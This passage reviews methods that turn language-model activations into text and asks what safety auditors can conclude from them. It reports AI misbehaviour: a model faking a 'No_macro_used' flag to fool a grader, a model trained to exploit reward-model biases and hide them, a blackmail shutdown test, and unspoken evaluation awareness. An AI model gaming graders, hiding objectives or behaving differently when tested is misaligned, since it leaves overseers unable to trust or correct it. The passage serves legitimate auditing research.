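They also replaced the web text used for context prediction with the target model's own reasoning. Predicting how a web page continues mostly requires knowing what came before. When the target model wrote the continuation, its activations should contain more of what the oracle has to predict. Finally, they gave the oracle activations from several neighboring layers and doubled the injection strength.

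They built AObench, a set of eleven tests for activation oracles, to measure the effect. One test takes activations from the same words after different earlier contexts and checks whether the oracle's answers differ, so an oracle that recovers only those words would fail. Another counts how often the oracle gets the domain of a problem completely wrong, as with the ice cubes and the hens.

AObench also scores yes/no questions by the probabilities an oracle gives to "Yes" and "No", rather than by its written answer. Oracles for Qwen models tend to answer "No" to everything, so the original oracle was right only 50 percent of the time when asked whether a response was sycophantic. When Bauer and colleagues compared the probabilities instead, they found an AUROC of 0.83, so the oracle had extracted useful information that didn't show in its written answers.

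The average AObench score, corrected for chance, rose from 0.244 with the original recipe to 0.435 with the full new one. The new questions alone raised it to 0.310, the largest single step. The specificity score, which is low for vague answers, rose from 0.076 to 0.205.

The oracle at first invented details more often with the new questions, which Bauer and colleagues attribute to its more specific claims. Otherwise, the hallucination score (higher is better) rose steadily from 68.8 to 84.6 percent. Doubling the injection strength accounted for about the last 6 points. The score averages four tests, including one on predicting numbers and one on noticing missing information, so it is not the percentage of the oracle's claims that are true.

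Bauer and colleagues call the gains in capability marginal. In their ICML abstract, they are also less positive about using several layers, which lowered the training loss but didn't improve later test results much. In one early run, they trained a model on the same task with the preceding text in place of the activations, and it did about as well as the oracle. They don't consider that run reliable, but if its result held up, much of the improvement came from better inference from text.

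New training data can also help with one kind of question and hurt with others. In *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026), researchers trained an activation oracle on data they had written for a model that reads transcripts directly. Its AUROC for detecting reward hacking (gaming a training reward) was 0.950, compared with 0.808 for an oracle trained on an existing data mix. It did worse on the other four tests, and the mean AUROC fell from 0.849 to 0.817. These tests measure detection, not how often the oracle invents details, but the results are a reason to evaluate a new data mix on more than the task it was written for.

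Bauer and colleagues also tried to train against invention and vagueness directly. They first used direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the preferred answer in each pair more likely relative to the rejected one. Training was unstable and often collapsed into repetitive outputs. They then tried reinforcement learning with a list of criteria, such as whether an answer is specific enough to be disproved and whether it changes when the activations come from a different context. Some test scores rose and others fell, and they are not confident that the resulting oracle is more useful.

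They consider the judge model the main obstacle, because it could not reliably tell good answers from bad ones even with explicit criteria. This is hard for any judge, since an answer about why a model is about to change course may be specific and plausible but wrong, and the text alone may not reveal the error.

### Rebuilding the text before answering

AVPO (Activation Verbalization through Preference Optimization) makes the judge's task easier because the judge can compare the output with an original text. Zhao and colleagues split the work between two models. The first, the inverter, receives one activation and a fixed instruction, and attempts to reconstruct the text the target model had processed. The second, an ordinary language model, answers questions from the reconstructed text alone.

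The inverter never receives the question, so "What is the patient's name?" cannot prompt it to invent a name. If the rebuilt text contains no name, the second model can decline to answer. In the main test on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the final version of AVPO left about 7 percent of questions unanswered, while the activation oracle, LatentQA and UAV answered nearly all of them.

Zhao and colleagues first trained the inverter on about 166,000 texts of up to 64 tokens. They then had it write eight versions of each text, scored them, and used DPO to favor the better ones. The score was

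$$R = 0.35\,G + 0.35\,D + 0.30\,A$$

Here $G$ and $D$ measure how well another model can answer a question about the gist and one about a detail from the rebuilt text. $A$ compares the names and numbers in the two texts:

$$A = \frac{2PQ}{P+Q}$$

$P$ is the share of names and numbers in the rebuilt text that also appear in the original, and $Q$ is the share of names and numbers in the original that also appear in the rebuilt text.

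This part of the score penalizes invention only mildly. Suppose the original contains Bergen, Stavanger and the number 12. A version that contains only Bergen scores 0.5. Adding the correct 12 raises the score to 0.8, and adding a wrong number lowers it to 0.4. A guess therefore raises the expected score whenever it has more than a 25 percent chance of being right.

Zhao and colleagues compared different scores by running one round of DPO with each, using Qwen3-4B as both the target model and the inverter. All figures are on a 0–100 scale.

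| Training after the first stage | Gist | Detail | Names and numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.4 | 33.5 | 23.2 |
| DPO, gist only | 36.3 | 42.2 | 20.1 |
| DPO, names and numbers only | 24.9 | 33.8 | 24.2 |
| DPO, combined score | 33.4 | 40.3 | 22.8 |
| Ordinary training on the preferred versions | 25.7 | 34.4 | 24.5 |

Preference training improved answers about both gist and details, but barely improved those about names and numbers. Including names and numbers in the combined score mostly prevented the decline that came with rewarding gist alone. Training on only the better versions hardly helped (last row), which suggests that the inverter needs to learn from the contrast between better and worse ones.

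On the Llama activations, four rounds of DPO raised the average of the gist and detail scores from 46 to 61, compared with 49 for the best competing verbalizer. A much smaller inverter, Qwen3-4B, reached 62. The rebuilt texts also became more repetitive. For Llama, the share of outputs in which at least half of the four-word sequences were repeats rose from under 1 percent to 28 percent.

The clinical test shows what else AVPO gave up.

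| | Before DPO | After four rounds | No context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name correct | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Name invented | 6 | 10 | 0 |
| Sex correct | 96 | 70 | 70 |
| Age within two years | 49 | 27 | 20 |
| Main complaint | 38 | 51 | 11 |
| Further finding | 11 | 12 | 0 |

AVPO invented few names before preference training (DPO) and slightly more afterwards, so the low rate must come from the first stage and from withholding the question from the inverter. DPO improved the description of the complaint but removed information the inverter had recovered before, including the patient's sex. Zhao and colleagues think this is because their reward rarely depended on such attributes. The version before DPO would be better for a reader who cares about age or sex.

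The rebuilt text also helps locate errors. If it contains a false name, the inverter made the mistake, and if the name appears only in the answer, the second model did.

### What an average leaves out

Lek and colleagues instead changed the reward of an NLA. They start from the premise that an explanation usually fits many activations, and the reconstructor must return a single estimate for all of them.

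Let $H$ be an activation of length 1, drawn from those that fit an explanation $z$, and let $\mu$ be their average. For any estimate $u$ of length 1, the expected squared error is

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|H-u\|^2 = 1 + 1 - 2\,u\cdot\mathbb{E}[H] = 2 - 2\,u\cdot\mu$$

As in the example with the five kings, the best estimate points in the same direction as the average. Then $u\cdot\mu = \|\mu\|$, and the error is

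$$2 - 2\,\|\mu\|$$

Even a perfect reconstructor's score therefore depends only on the average of the activations that fit the explanation. An extra detail that rules out some of these activations without changing the average does not improve the score.

Lek and colleagues illustrate this with four equally likely activations in a plane, pointing right, left, up and down. Their average is zero, so the lowest possible error without an explanation is 2. The explanation "horizontal" rules out half of them, but the average of right and left is also zero, so the error is still 2. The explanation is true and informative, but it gets the same reward as no explanation.

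Their method, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation along with the explanation:

$$x = a\,h + b\,\epsilon, \qquad a^2 + b^2 = 1$$

Here $\epsilon$ is random noise, and the reconstructor must estimate the activation before the noise was added. Suppose the true activation points right, at $(1, 0)$, and the noisy copy, divided by $a$, is $(0.55, 0.5)$. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.6 on this scale, right has a probability of 51 percent and up has 44 percent. The best estimate is about $(0.48, 0.41)$, with a squared error of 0.44. The explanation "horizontal" rules out up, so the best estimate becomes $(0.91, 0)$ and the error falls to 0.008, which now earns the explanation a reward.

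Flow-NLA adds up the errors over a wide range of noise levels. The noisy copy reveals the activation regardless of the explanation when there is almost no noise, and the task is the same as ordinary reconstruction when there is almost nothing but noise. In Lek and colleagues' runs, about 96 percent of the variation that ranked explanations came from the levels in between. The total is a lower bound on the log-probability of the activation given the explanation, apart from a term that does not depend on the explanation.

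A reward based on log-probability could also give details more weight, as the example of the five equally likely kings suggests. In that example, conveying the topic reduced the reconstruction error by about 1.86, assuming 1,000 equally likely topics. When names were right 30 percent of the time, a right name scored only 0.026 better than a wrong one, about a seventieth of the gain from the topic. With an ideal log-probability reward, the gain from the topic would be $\log 1000 \approx 6.9$, and a right name would score $\log(0.3/0.175) \approx 0.54$ better than a wrong one, about a thirteenth of that gain.

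Lek and colleagues compared Flow-NLA with the ordinary NLAs they had trained on the same models. They again measured the share of claims that failed (assertion risk) and how much of the explanation those claims took up (token coverage).

| Target model | Reward | Assertion risk | Token coverage | Classification accuracy | Writing defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | ordinary | 83.7 | 68.3 | 79.7 | 1.63 |
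| Qwen2.5-7B | Flow-NLA | 71.9 | 54.7 | 80.3 | 0.99 |
| Gemma-3-12B | ordinary | 77.8 | 44.2 | 84.2 | 1.38 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Flow-NLA | 60.8 | 33.8 | 83.8 | 0.89 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | ordinary | 81.3 | 41.5 | 77.5 | 1.50 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | Flow-NLA | 72.8 | 38.9 | 78.4 | 0.75 |

Assertion risk was 8.5 to 17 points lower with Flow-NLA, and classification accuracy changed by at most one point. Predictions of whether the target model would answer or refuse were 2 points better for Gemma, 2 points worse for Qwen and 4 points worse for Apertus. The explanations apparently did not become more accurate just by becoming less informative.

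Even so, 61 to 73 percent of the checkable claims still failed. Averaged over later training, the risk stayed near or below its level after the warm start, whereas ordinary training raised it. Flow-NLA therefore mostly prevents training from raising the risk, and the verbalizer still makes many of the false claims it learned to make from the summaries.

It is also uncertain how much of the improvement comes from the new reward. Flow-NLA uses a different kind of reconstructor with its own warm start, and it scores explanations with a running average of the reconstructor's weights, which makes the reward change more gradually. Lek and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot attribute the whole effect to the reward because of technical differences between the runs. The reward also does not require claims to be true, so a false name that helps predict the activation can still earn a high score.

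### Rewarding names that match the text

A more direct proposal, from July 2026, adds a term to the NLA reward for names and numbers that appear in the source text $x$:

$$r = -\|h - R(z)\|^2 + \lambda\, g(z, x)$$

Here $g$ is the share of names and numbers in the explanation that a simple text search finds in the passage, and $\lambda$ is the weight of the new term. If an explanation gives "Jungjong" and "1519" but the passage contains only the year, $g$ is 0.5. In an informal test on one model, more names and numbers matched the passage after training with this reward, and reconstruction stayed about as good.

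Unlike reconstruction, this reward penalizes every false name. It also treats a correct forecast as an error, so an NLA that named Jungjong just before the model wrote his name would lose points. Because $g$ is a share, an NLA can raise it by keeping one safe number and dropping all the uncertain names. Bazzani and Mossing ran into a similar problem when they rewarded true claims.

Lek and colleagues object that checking explanations against the source text would bias the explanations away from what can be extracted from the activation. A verbalizer that mentions Jungjong in its explanation of every passage about 1519 could score well without reading his name from the activation. The explanations would contain fewer errors, but the correct names would be weaker evidence about the target model's state.

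In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto tried to reward a verbalizer for grounded claims. A claim is grounded if changing it changes the reconstructed activation. He used two methods, training on only the explanations that scored well and reinforcement learning with a separate reward for each clause. Both raised the reward, but when he changed claims one by one in a separate check, no more of them were grounded than before. The verbalizer had merged and rearranged sentences, which changed the units being rewarded.

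Even a successful version of this would not have guaranteed true claims, because it would also reward the false words in private codes.

### Narrower channels

An ordinary verbalizer receives the whole activation and uses millions of trained weights to turn it into text. Restricting the input or the number of trained weights might reduce the number of invented details.

Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Concept Decoders*, restrict the input. An encoder compares each activation with 32,768 learned directions, called concepts, and keeps only the 16 that match most strongly:

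$$a' = W_{\text{emb}}\,\text{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}\,a + b)$$

The decoder, a lightly retrained copy of the target model, answers questions using $a'$ and has no access to the original activation $a$. The encoder never receives the questions, so it can't choose concepts to suit them. The two first learn together by predicting web text, and the decoder then learns to answer questions about what the target model assumes about its user.

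This design lets a researcher trace each answer to a short list of concepts. When Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refused harmful requests, its refusals usually cited the user's safety, but about half of the decoder's answers mentioned legal liability. In 48 of 50 cases, one of the strongest concepts had a description that included legal contexts, but this is weak support because the description also covered full stops and references to future events. A similar test on arithmetic is more convincing. Llama often ranks 9.11 above 9.9, and about 30 percent of the decoder's answers mentioned times and dates. Date concepts were active in over 90 percent of cases, and earlier research had corrected the error by suppressing neurons related to dates.

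The concepts can also suggest false details. For a message about hormonal imbalances from a user the model inferred was male, the relevant concepts included one for the name "Jeff" and one for "Luis", though neither name was in the message. These concepts helped the decoder infer the user's sex, but a decoder that repeated them as names would be inventing details. Because the decoder is a language model, it can also fill the gaps between 16 concepts with plausible text.

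The bottleneck can also remove information the reader needs. Huang and colleagues used several tricks to get Llama to give dangerous instructions, then tested whether the decoder identified the harmful request. When the request was disguised as a dream, the decoder identified it in 50 percent of cases, while all other methods stayed below 30 percent. But for another trick, removing the bottleneck more than tripled the decoder's performance.

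Pepper, McKenzie and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts*, restrict what the verbalizer can learn. They leave the language model unchanged and train only a small adapter that converts an activation $h$ into a vector the model can use in place of a word:

$$f(h) = \alpha h + b$$

Here $\alpha$ is a single number and $b$ is a vector, so the adapter for Llama-3.1-8B has 4,097 trained values. The training examples are vectors with known labels, such as sparse autoencoder features with their descriptions, or activations from prompts like "Tell me about" followed by a Wikipedia topic.

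*Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts* presents its adapter, in a lay summary, as a remedy for explanations that sound sensible but are entirely made up. On Wikipedia topics outside the training set, the untrained method's description was closest to the correct topic about 1 percent of the time, compared with 79 percent for the small adapter and 94 percent for a larger one with 16.8 million trained parameters.

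Pepper and colleagues found that the larger adapter transferred poorly to sparse autoencoder features, where its descriptions were worse than the untrained method's, while the small adapter's were better. When they trained the larger adapter on such features, it largely memorized the training labels, with a loss of 0.64 on those and 1.74 on new ones. A verbalizer with less capacity to memorize labels seems to depend more on the vector it receives.

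However, the vector $b$ accounts for about 85 percent of the improvement in predicting labels, and it can't carry information about any particular activation because it is the same for all of them. Pepper and colleagues describe it as a prior for interpretation, while the activation supplies the specific meaning. Much of what the adapter learns is therefore how descriptions usually look, which is also how verbalizers learn to invent details.

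Short labels for single topics leave little room for a false name or quotation, so these results are evidence about how well the adapter captures the gist. They don't measure whether it would invent fewer details when describing an activation from the middle of a long document.

### Training the target model

RECAP (Readable Encodings via Co-trained Auxiliary Predictors), from *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, is the only one of these remedies that deals with details missing from the activation. It adds small linear classifiers, called heads, to the target model during training. Each head reads an activation and predicts some chosen content, such as the object mentioned earlier in a story. The target model then trains on both tasks at once:

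$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{language}} + w\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{heads}}$$

The extra term rewards the model for keeping a detail such as the compass readable at the chosen layer, even when the model doesn't need that detail to predict the next word. The weight $w$ sets how much the term counts relative to ordinary text prediction.

In Dingeto's synthetic stories, new probes fitted after training could read all of the chosen content. Explanations from new NLAs were correct about that content almost 100 percent of the time, and the NLAs' private codes disappeared. The target model's loss on ordinary text rose by only 0.001. The NLAs still made up the later activities and endings, but changing those false claims no longer affected the reconstruction, so a grounding test could separate them from the true ones.

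The results carried over only partly to Pythia-160M, where Dingeto used RECAP to keep the 64 chosen words readable.

| | Without RECAP | With RECAP |
|---|---|---|
| Stated words that are in the text | 6% | 44–46% |
| Words in the text that the NLA states | 7% | 29% |

Both figures improved even though the explanations stated fewer words, so the NLA did not raise its accuracy just by leaving words out. More than half of the words it stated were still false. Neither a larger reconstructor nor a direct reward for true words closed the gap between the verbalizer and a probe. The verbalizer still has to learn to report the content that RECAP makes available.

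RECAP helps probes more directly. When a probe checked the NLA's claims about the chosen words, it ranked true claims above false ones with an AUROC of 0.965, compared with 0.823 without RECAP. Someone who trains a model this way might therefore use the probe to check for the chosen words and use the NLA's prose for everything else.

Keeping 64 words readable increased the loss on ordinary text by 0.010, which is within the margin of error. With 512 words the increase was 0.14 to 0.20. The first attempt with 512 words failed because each word was so rare that a head could get a low loss by always predicting that it was absent. The failure was not visible in the heads' loss, but new probes found nothing readable. Dingeto fixed this by giving equal weight to present and absent words.

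RECAP helps only with content that someone has chosen in advance. In a test where an adversary replaced true words in explanations with false ones, probes for words outside the chosen set did no better on the RECAP model (AUROC 0.66) than on an ordinary one (0.70). RECAP can therefore help with dates or place names, which a developer can list beforehand, but not with an objective that nobody knows the model has.

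The method also requires access to the target model's training, and the effect fades within a few hundred steps of further training unless the heads stay in place. When Dingeto altered the activation at the chosen layer, the model's behavior barely changed, so the readable compass may serve mainly the heads. If so, a true statement about the compass reveals little about how the model chooses its next word.

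### Choosing among the remedies

The table shows which cause of invention each remedy addresses. The last column does not apply to oracles, AVPO, concept decoders and adapters because they don't train on a reconstruction score for activations.

| Remedy | Missing content | Guessing | Lenient reconstruction score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better oracle questions | only by reading more activations or layers | partly | – |
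| AVPO | no | yes, mostly by omission | – |
| Flow-NLA | no | indirectly | partly |
| Reward for matching names | no | partly | yes, for names and numbers in the text |
| Concept decoders | no | no, but answers are easier to trace | – |
| Small adapters | no | not tested on details | – |
| RECAP | yes, for chosen content | no | no |

The published scores don't show which remedy works best, because the studies tested different things. Zhao and colleagues tested single activations from short texts, Bauer and colleagues mostly tested a model's reasoning over many tokens, and Lek and colleagues counted claims in free-form paragraphs. A fair comparison would give each verbalizer the same activations and count correct, vague, omitted and invented details separately.

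For a model that can't be retrained, AVPO has the best evidence for reducing invented names, and Flow-NLA has the best evidence for reducing false claims in open-ended explanations. RECAP makes more sense for a developer who knows which facts later checks will need. It could also be combined with AVPO or Flow-NLA, since it changes the activations and they change how a verbalizer reads them.

None of these methods removes details that can't be read from the activations from the descriptions that verbalizers learn from. A probe could first test whether activations like the one from the Korea passage contain the king's name. If they don't, the reference description would say "a Korean king", and the verbalizer would learn to write that when the activation doesn't identify the king. This would require a probe for each kind of detail, so it would be easier for dates and common names than for quotations.

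## What an auditor can conclude

An auditor is a person or AI agent that looks for dangerous or unexplained behavior in a model, often before its release. Anthropic already uses NLAs for this. In one training task, Claude Mythos Preview was told not to use macros, but it used one anyway and set a variable called "No_macro_used" to "True" at the top of its script. Its output didn't mention grading, but according to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the NLA's explanations described the variable as a trick to mislead a grader. Bazzani and Mossing report that researchers found similar signs of reasoning about a grader while training Claude Opus 4.8.

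Auditors cannot check an explanation's claims about a model's beliefs against the transcript. Anthropic advises them to read explanations for themes rather than single claims, and to look for confirmation from other methods. Reading for themes is good advice if explanations usually get a text's themes right, if they are about as reliable on the model's beliefs as on the text, and if audits need nothing more specific than a theme.

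### Themes of the text

The evidence about the text itself is fairly good. The Opus 4.6 NLA's claims about themes are correct more than twice as often as its claims about names and details, and recurring claims are more reliable than others.

But these results come from a large model. In the NLAs for smaller open models, more than three quarters of checkable claims failed, and activation oracles sometimes fail to identify the subject at all. An auditor who works with an open model should therefore first measure how often its NLA gets themes right.

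Accuracy about the text is also of little direct use, because the auditor can read the text. It matters mainly because an auditor who sees that an NLA usually gets a text's themes right may be inclined to believe it when it describes a plan or a suspicion. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that their measurements of false claims cover only claims about the text, so that accuracy may not extend to plans or suspicions.

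### Whether the model thinks it is a test

The most thorough attempt to test claims about beliefs concerns evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing it. A model that recognizes a test may behave better than it would in real use. Some models write down their suspicion, but a model could also suspect a test without mentioning it.

In one of Anthropic's safety tests, Opus 4.6 learns that an engineer called Kyle is going to shut it down and that he is having an affair. The test measures whether the model will blackmail him. In one transcript it decided not to, and its written reasoning expressed no suspicion about the scenario, but the NLA's explanations included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me."

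To measure how many transcripts produced explanations that referred to a test, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the NLA on 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript. A grader model judged whether each explanation referred to a test, and the transcript counted as "aware" if at least one did. Two of the researchers graded 186 explanations by hand and agreed with the grader on 97 percent of them. The hardest part was separating explanations that refer to a test from those that only describe the format of a task.

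Nobody can observe what the model believes, so the researchers varied conditions that should make it more or less suspicious and checked whether the measure changed as expected.

The first comparison was between tests and real use. The measure exceeded 5 percent on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the model never said it suspected a test. Anthropic gives the rate as 16 percent for a test of destructive actions during coding and 26 percent for SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark. The rate was under 1 percent in ordinary conversations on claude.ai. The NLA also flagged 2 of 50 transcripts of internal coding work, and both were conversations about designing evaluations.

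The researchers then took the difference between the model's activations on a prompt saying it was being tested and its activations on a matched control prompt. They steered the model by adding this difference at every layer during six evaluations. The measure rose on all six, and it fell on all six when they subtracted the difference instead.

Finally, Claude rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to make them more realistic. A multiple-choice chemistry question became a message from someone who had just analyzed a compound in the lab and wanted to know which of four substances it was. The measure fell or stayed the same on all eleven, although several of the differences were small enough to be noise.

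The authors conclude that NLAs can detect unspoken evaluation awareness, but they treat the measure as relative. A figure of 26 percent doesn't mean that the model is 26 percent sure of a test, or that it suspects one in 26 percent of cases. The number of tokens alone can change the result a great deal. If each explanation refers to a test with probability $p$, independently of the others, the share of flagged transcripts is

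$$1 - (1-p)^{50}$$

The 26 percent share for SWE-bench then corresponds to a $p$ of about 0.6 percent, and the 4 percent share for internal coding work to about 0.08 percent. With 500 tokens per transcript instead of 50, the same values of $p$ would give flags in 95 percent of the SWE-bench transcripts and 34 percent of the internal coding transcripts. SWE-bench still has the higher share, but neither share is an estimate of how often the model suspects a test.

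The 4 percent figure is also rough. Two cases in 50 are compatible with a true rate from about 0.5 to 14 percent, so an evaluation with a rate barely above 5 percent may not differ from ordinary coding work.

### Where the theme of testing comes from

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld accept that these experiments reveal a state that differs between tests and real use, but object that none of them shows the state is a belief. A state that encodes how artificial a prompt is, or whether it is formatted like a benchmark, would differ in the same way.

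The idea that the text is a test could also come from the verbalizer. It starts as a copy of Claude, so it can probably recognize benchmark questions. If an activation encodes only a difficult chemistry question with four options, the verbalizer could infer that the text is a test and include that in its explanation, even if the target model had not inferred this.

Some of the published examples would fit this account. The grader accepted "Consistent with swebench task format" and "Thinking through a complex GPQA-style question" as signs of awareness. (GPQA is a set of difficult science questions.) A reader who recognized the format could have written either phrase to describe the text. The phrase about a scenario "designed to manipulate me" is harder to explain this way, but a verbalizer that has learned about safety tests could still have supplied it.

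The low rate on claude.ai rules out a verbalizer that mentions tests everywhere, but not one that mentions them whenever the activation contains something typical of a test. Such a verbalizer would pass the comparison with real use, and rewriting a benchmark question as a casual message would make it mention tests less often.

Two results count against this explanation. The rate was also low in real conversations that had been flagged for harmful content or attempts to get around the model's safeguards. These look more like safety tests than ordinary conversations do, so a sinister subject is not enough to make the verbalizer mention a test. Subtracting the testing direction also lowered the measure, as expected if the explanations depended on that direction. But steering changed the model's responses as well as its activations, so the NLA was reading different text. The increase after adding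 the direction is weaker evidence, because the addition also reached the layer that the NLA reads. This increase shows that the verbalizer reports content about testing when someone puts it there.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspect that a verbalizer can't infer much beyond what the activation encodes, because it receives one activation and not the whole transcript. They call this speculation, but use it to argue for NLAs over asking the model afterwards whether the transcript was a test, since the model could then combine clues it had not combined at the time. But a verbalizer that recovers a benchmark's format could supply "test" from its own knowledge, just as it can supply "dollar" after recovering "United States".

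A control could help separate the two accounts. The researchers could delete every reference to testing from the explanations, then ask a fresh copy of Claude whether the remaining text comes from a test. If the copy answers yes for the same transcripts that the NLA flagged, the verbalizer could have drawn the conclusion by itself. If it can't tell, the activation probably carried something more specific.

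For now, an auditor can use the measure to compare two versions of a test and pick the one that produces fewer mentions of testing. There is good evidence that Opus 4.6 represents something different during tests, but weaker evidence that the difference is a belief about being tested, and that evidence comes from a case that is unusually easy to control. Researchers can make a prompt look more or less like a test, but they have no equally simple way to vary a model's secret goal that they don't know about.

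### Cases where a theme was enough

The replies in Russian are the best example of a recurring theme in the explanations helping an auditor. The explanations repeatedly described the user as really a Russian speaker, before anything in the prompt could plausibly have suggested it. The researchers therefore suspected that training had taught the model to look for hints of a user's "real" language. Translated prompts with untranslated answers would teach that, and the researchers later found such data.

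This result would hold even if the explanations were wrong about every name and quotation. They only had to point towards the user's language, and the training data then provided proof that did not depend on the NLA.

In the case of the rigged calculation tool, the explanations suggested that Opus 4.6 had worked out its answer while reading the question and later used that answer instead of the tool's. The attribution graph confirmed this.

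But the same explanations also contained the theme of deception. An auditor who only collected themes might have reported that the model planned to deceive the user. The researchers rejected that reading because deception came up only at the answer. The theme was enough to suggest where to look, but the researchers needed the position of the claims and a second method to choose between "stored answer" and "planned deception".

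### Cases where the detail is the finding

The hidden-objective audit used the version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that had learned about the made-up Oxford study. The study listed 52 supposed biases of reward models, and further training had taught the model to exploit 47 of them and to hide this. For example, the model added chocolate to recipes because, according to the study, reward models score such recipes higher.

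Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 audit this model. To succeed, the auditor had to show in its report that the model contained knowledge of the biases as a documented phenomenon, not just list odd habits. According to Anthropic, the auditor succeeded in 12 to 15 percent of attempts with an NLA and no access to the training data, and in less than 3 percent without an NLA, even when it had other interpretability tools.

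In a typical successful run, the auditor asked for a recipe, noticed the chocolate, and ran the NLA on the response. Some explanations described the behavior as a case of "known reward model biases", and this theme was enough for the auditor to succeed. The grading rules somewhat favor this kind of success, because the researchers had added a clause that credits evidence from the model's internals after finding that the earlier rules undervalued such reports. The NLA did not help the auditor find significantly more of the odd habits themselves.

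Some explanations also correctly named the Oxford study, which was one of the ways to win. But an auditor who followed the advice strictly would have ignored the name, since a university's name is the kind of detail that NLAs invent. Checking the name would also have been difficult. The study exists only in the training documents, so an auditor who searched the scientific literature would have found nothing and could reasonably have concluded that the NLA had made it up. The name may also have come from the verbalizer's own weights.

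In this case auditors could use the theme in place of the name. Those who could search the documents from the model's first stage of training often typed in "reward model" and found the Oxford study almost at once. Other findings require the exact detail. If a model is keeping the word "moon" secret, knowing that the theme is the night sky doesn't rule out "star" or "comet". If a developer needs to remove a backdoor (a hidden behavior that a particular input sets off), "an unusual phrase about dates" is too vague to identify the trigger.

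Verbalizers can sometimes name the exact word. In the secret-word game, the original activation oracle of Karvonen and colleagues named the word in 21 percent of cases, while the best earlier interpretability method did so in 4 percent. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applied NLAs to twelve models trained for the same game, without retraining the verbalizers. The secret word appeared in the explanations of 14 to 27 percent of tokens.

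The secret word appears in 14 percent of explanations, so if tokens were independent, an auditor who read 20 explanations would have about a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once. Recognizing it is harder, because the explanations also contain other words that aren't in the text. A useful control would be to run the same prompts through the original model, which was never taught a secret, and look for words that appear often only in the altered model's explanations. This requires a copy of the original model and an auditor who suspects that the secret is a word, which the players of this game know from the start.

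Backdoor triggers may be even harder to find with an NLA. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that a model with a backdoor may be unable to put its trigger into words, even when other methods can detect it. The NLA might then miss the trigger altogether, and reading its explanations more carefully would not help.

### What explanations add to the transcript

A correct explanation may not help an auditor, who might have guessed the same cause without it. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, raise this doubt about the best-known successes of NLAs. They described each behavior without giving its cause, and asked two older Claude models for their five most likely explanations, ten times each. The models' training ended before the NLA work came out, so they could not have remembered the answers. The table shows how often the cause found with the NLA was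 among the first three guesses.

| Behavior | Cause found with the NLA | Opus 4.1 | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering English prompts in another language | Faulty training data | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Ignoring the rigged tool | The model had its own answer | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Rhyming with "rabbit" | The model planned the rhyme | 8 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Repeating an answer its own working contradicts | It had memorized a wrong answer | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

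The people who wrote the descriptions knew the causes, which may have influenced what they included. Also, a list of guesses doesn't tell an auditor which one is right, and the persistent references to Russian gave the researchers a reason to search the training data. But giving them a reason to search is different from coming up with the idea. If a capable model can usually list the likely causes, an explanation is most valuable when it helps an auditor choose among them.

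Karvonen and colleagues tested this with CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), a system that finds unexpected behavior in a model's responses and investigates it by editing the prompt. In one case, Gemma-3-27B described a short function called randomNum, whose parameters are named "max" and "min". In 26 of 30 responses, it misstated the range of numbers the function returns. When the system renamed the parameters "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30 responses, so the original names had caused the error.

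Each experiment of this kind tests a claim that a certain edit would change how often the behavior occurs. The claim counts as true if the edit changed the rate by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if it changed the rate by 15 points or less. Another model, the predictor, reads the transcript and estimates the probability that the claim is true. It can also use one interpretability tool on the target model, up to five times. If the tool's output explains the behavior, the predictions should improve.

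They did not improve. The table gives the AUROC for 1,294 claims about Gemma-3-27B, where guessing would score 0.5.

| The predictor has | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.819 | 0.793 | 0.814 |
| Transcript and activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.784 | 0.810 |
| Transcript and NLA | 0.812 | 0.654 | 0.808 |
| Transcript and sparse autoencoder | 0.809 | 0.746 | 0.812 |

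Most of the differences are small, but Gemini did much worse with the NLA than without it. The tools didn't help with Qwen3-8B as the target either, and neither more tool calls nor more tokens per call made a difference.

The NLA's explanations usually covered both the part of the prompt that the edit changed and the behavior, but the predictor received an explicit statement that the first caused the second for only 3 of 479 true claims. Vaguer clues appeared for 47 percent of true claims and 30 percent of false ones, but adding them to the transcript-only predictions changed the AUROC by only 0.001. The predictor could already get nearly everything in them from the transcript.

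In an earlier run, reading the NLA's explanations for themes improved a prediction about Gemma. A user had pasted in code recovered from a compiled program, and Gemma wrongly explained one expression as a trick to prevent compiler optimizations. The predictor had to estimate how likely Gemma was to give the same explanation without the surrounding code. The NLA's explanations mentioned compiler optimization at every token and never mentioned recovered code. The predictor concluded that Gemma had memorized the association between the expression and compiler optimization, and correctly raised its probability from 0.25 to 0.72.

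In the other case, Gemma had to call a tool that looks up a streamer's goals on Twitch. The user had not named a channel, and Gemma filled in "xqc", a famous streamer's name that it had copied from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The NLA's explanations often described Gemma as thinking up famous streamers, with invented examples such as Ninja. These explanations misled the predictor, which lowered its probability for the correct answer from 0.56 to 0.32. Ignoring the invented names would not have helped, because the theme of famous streamers was itself misleading.

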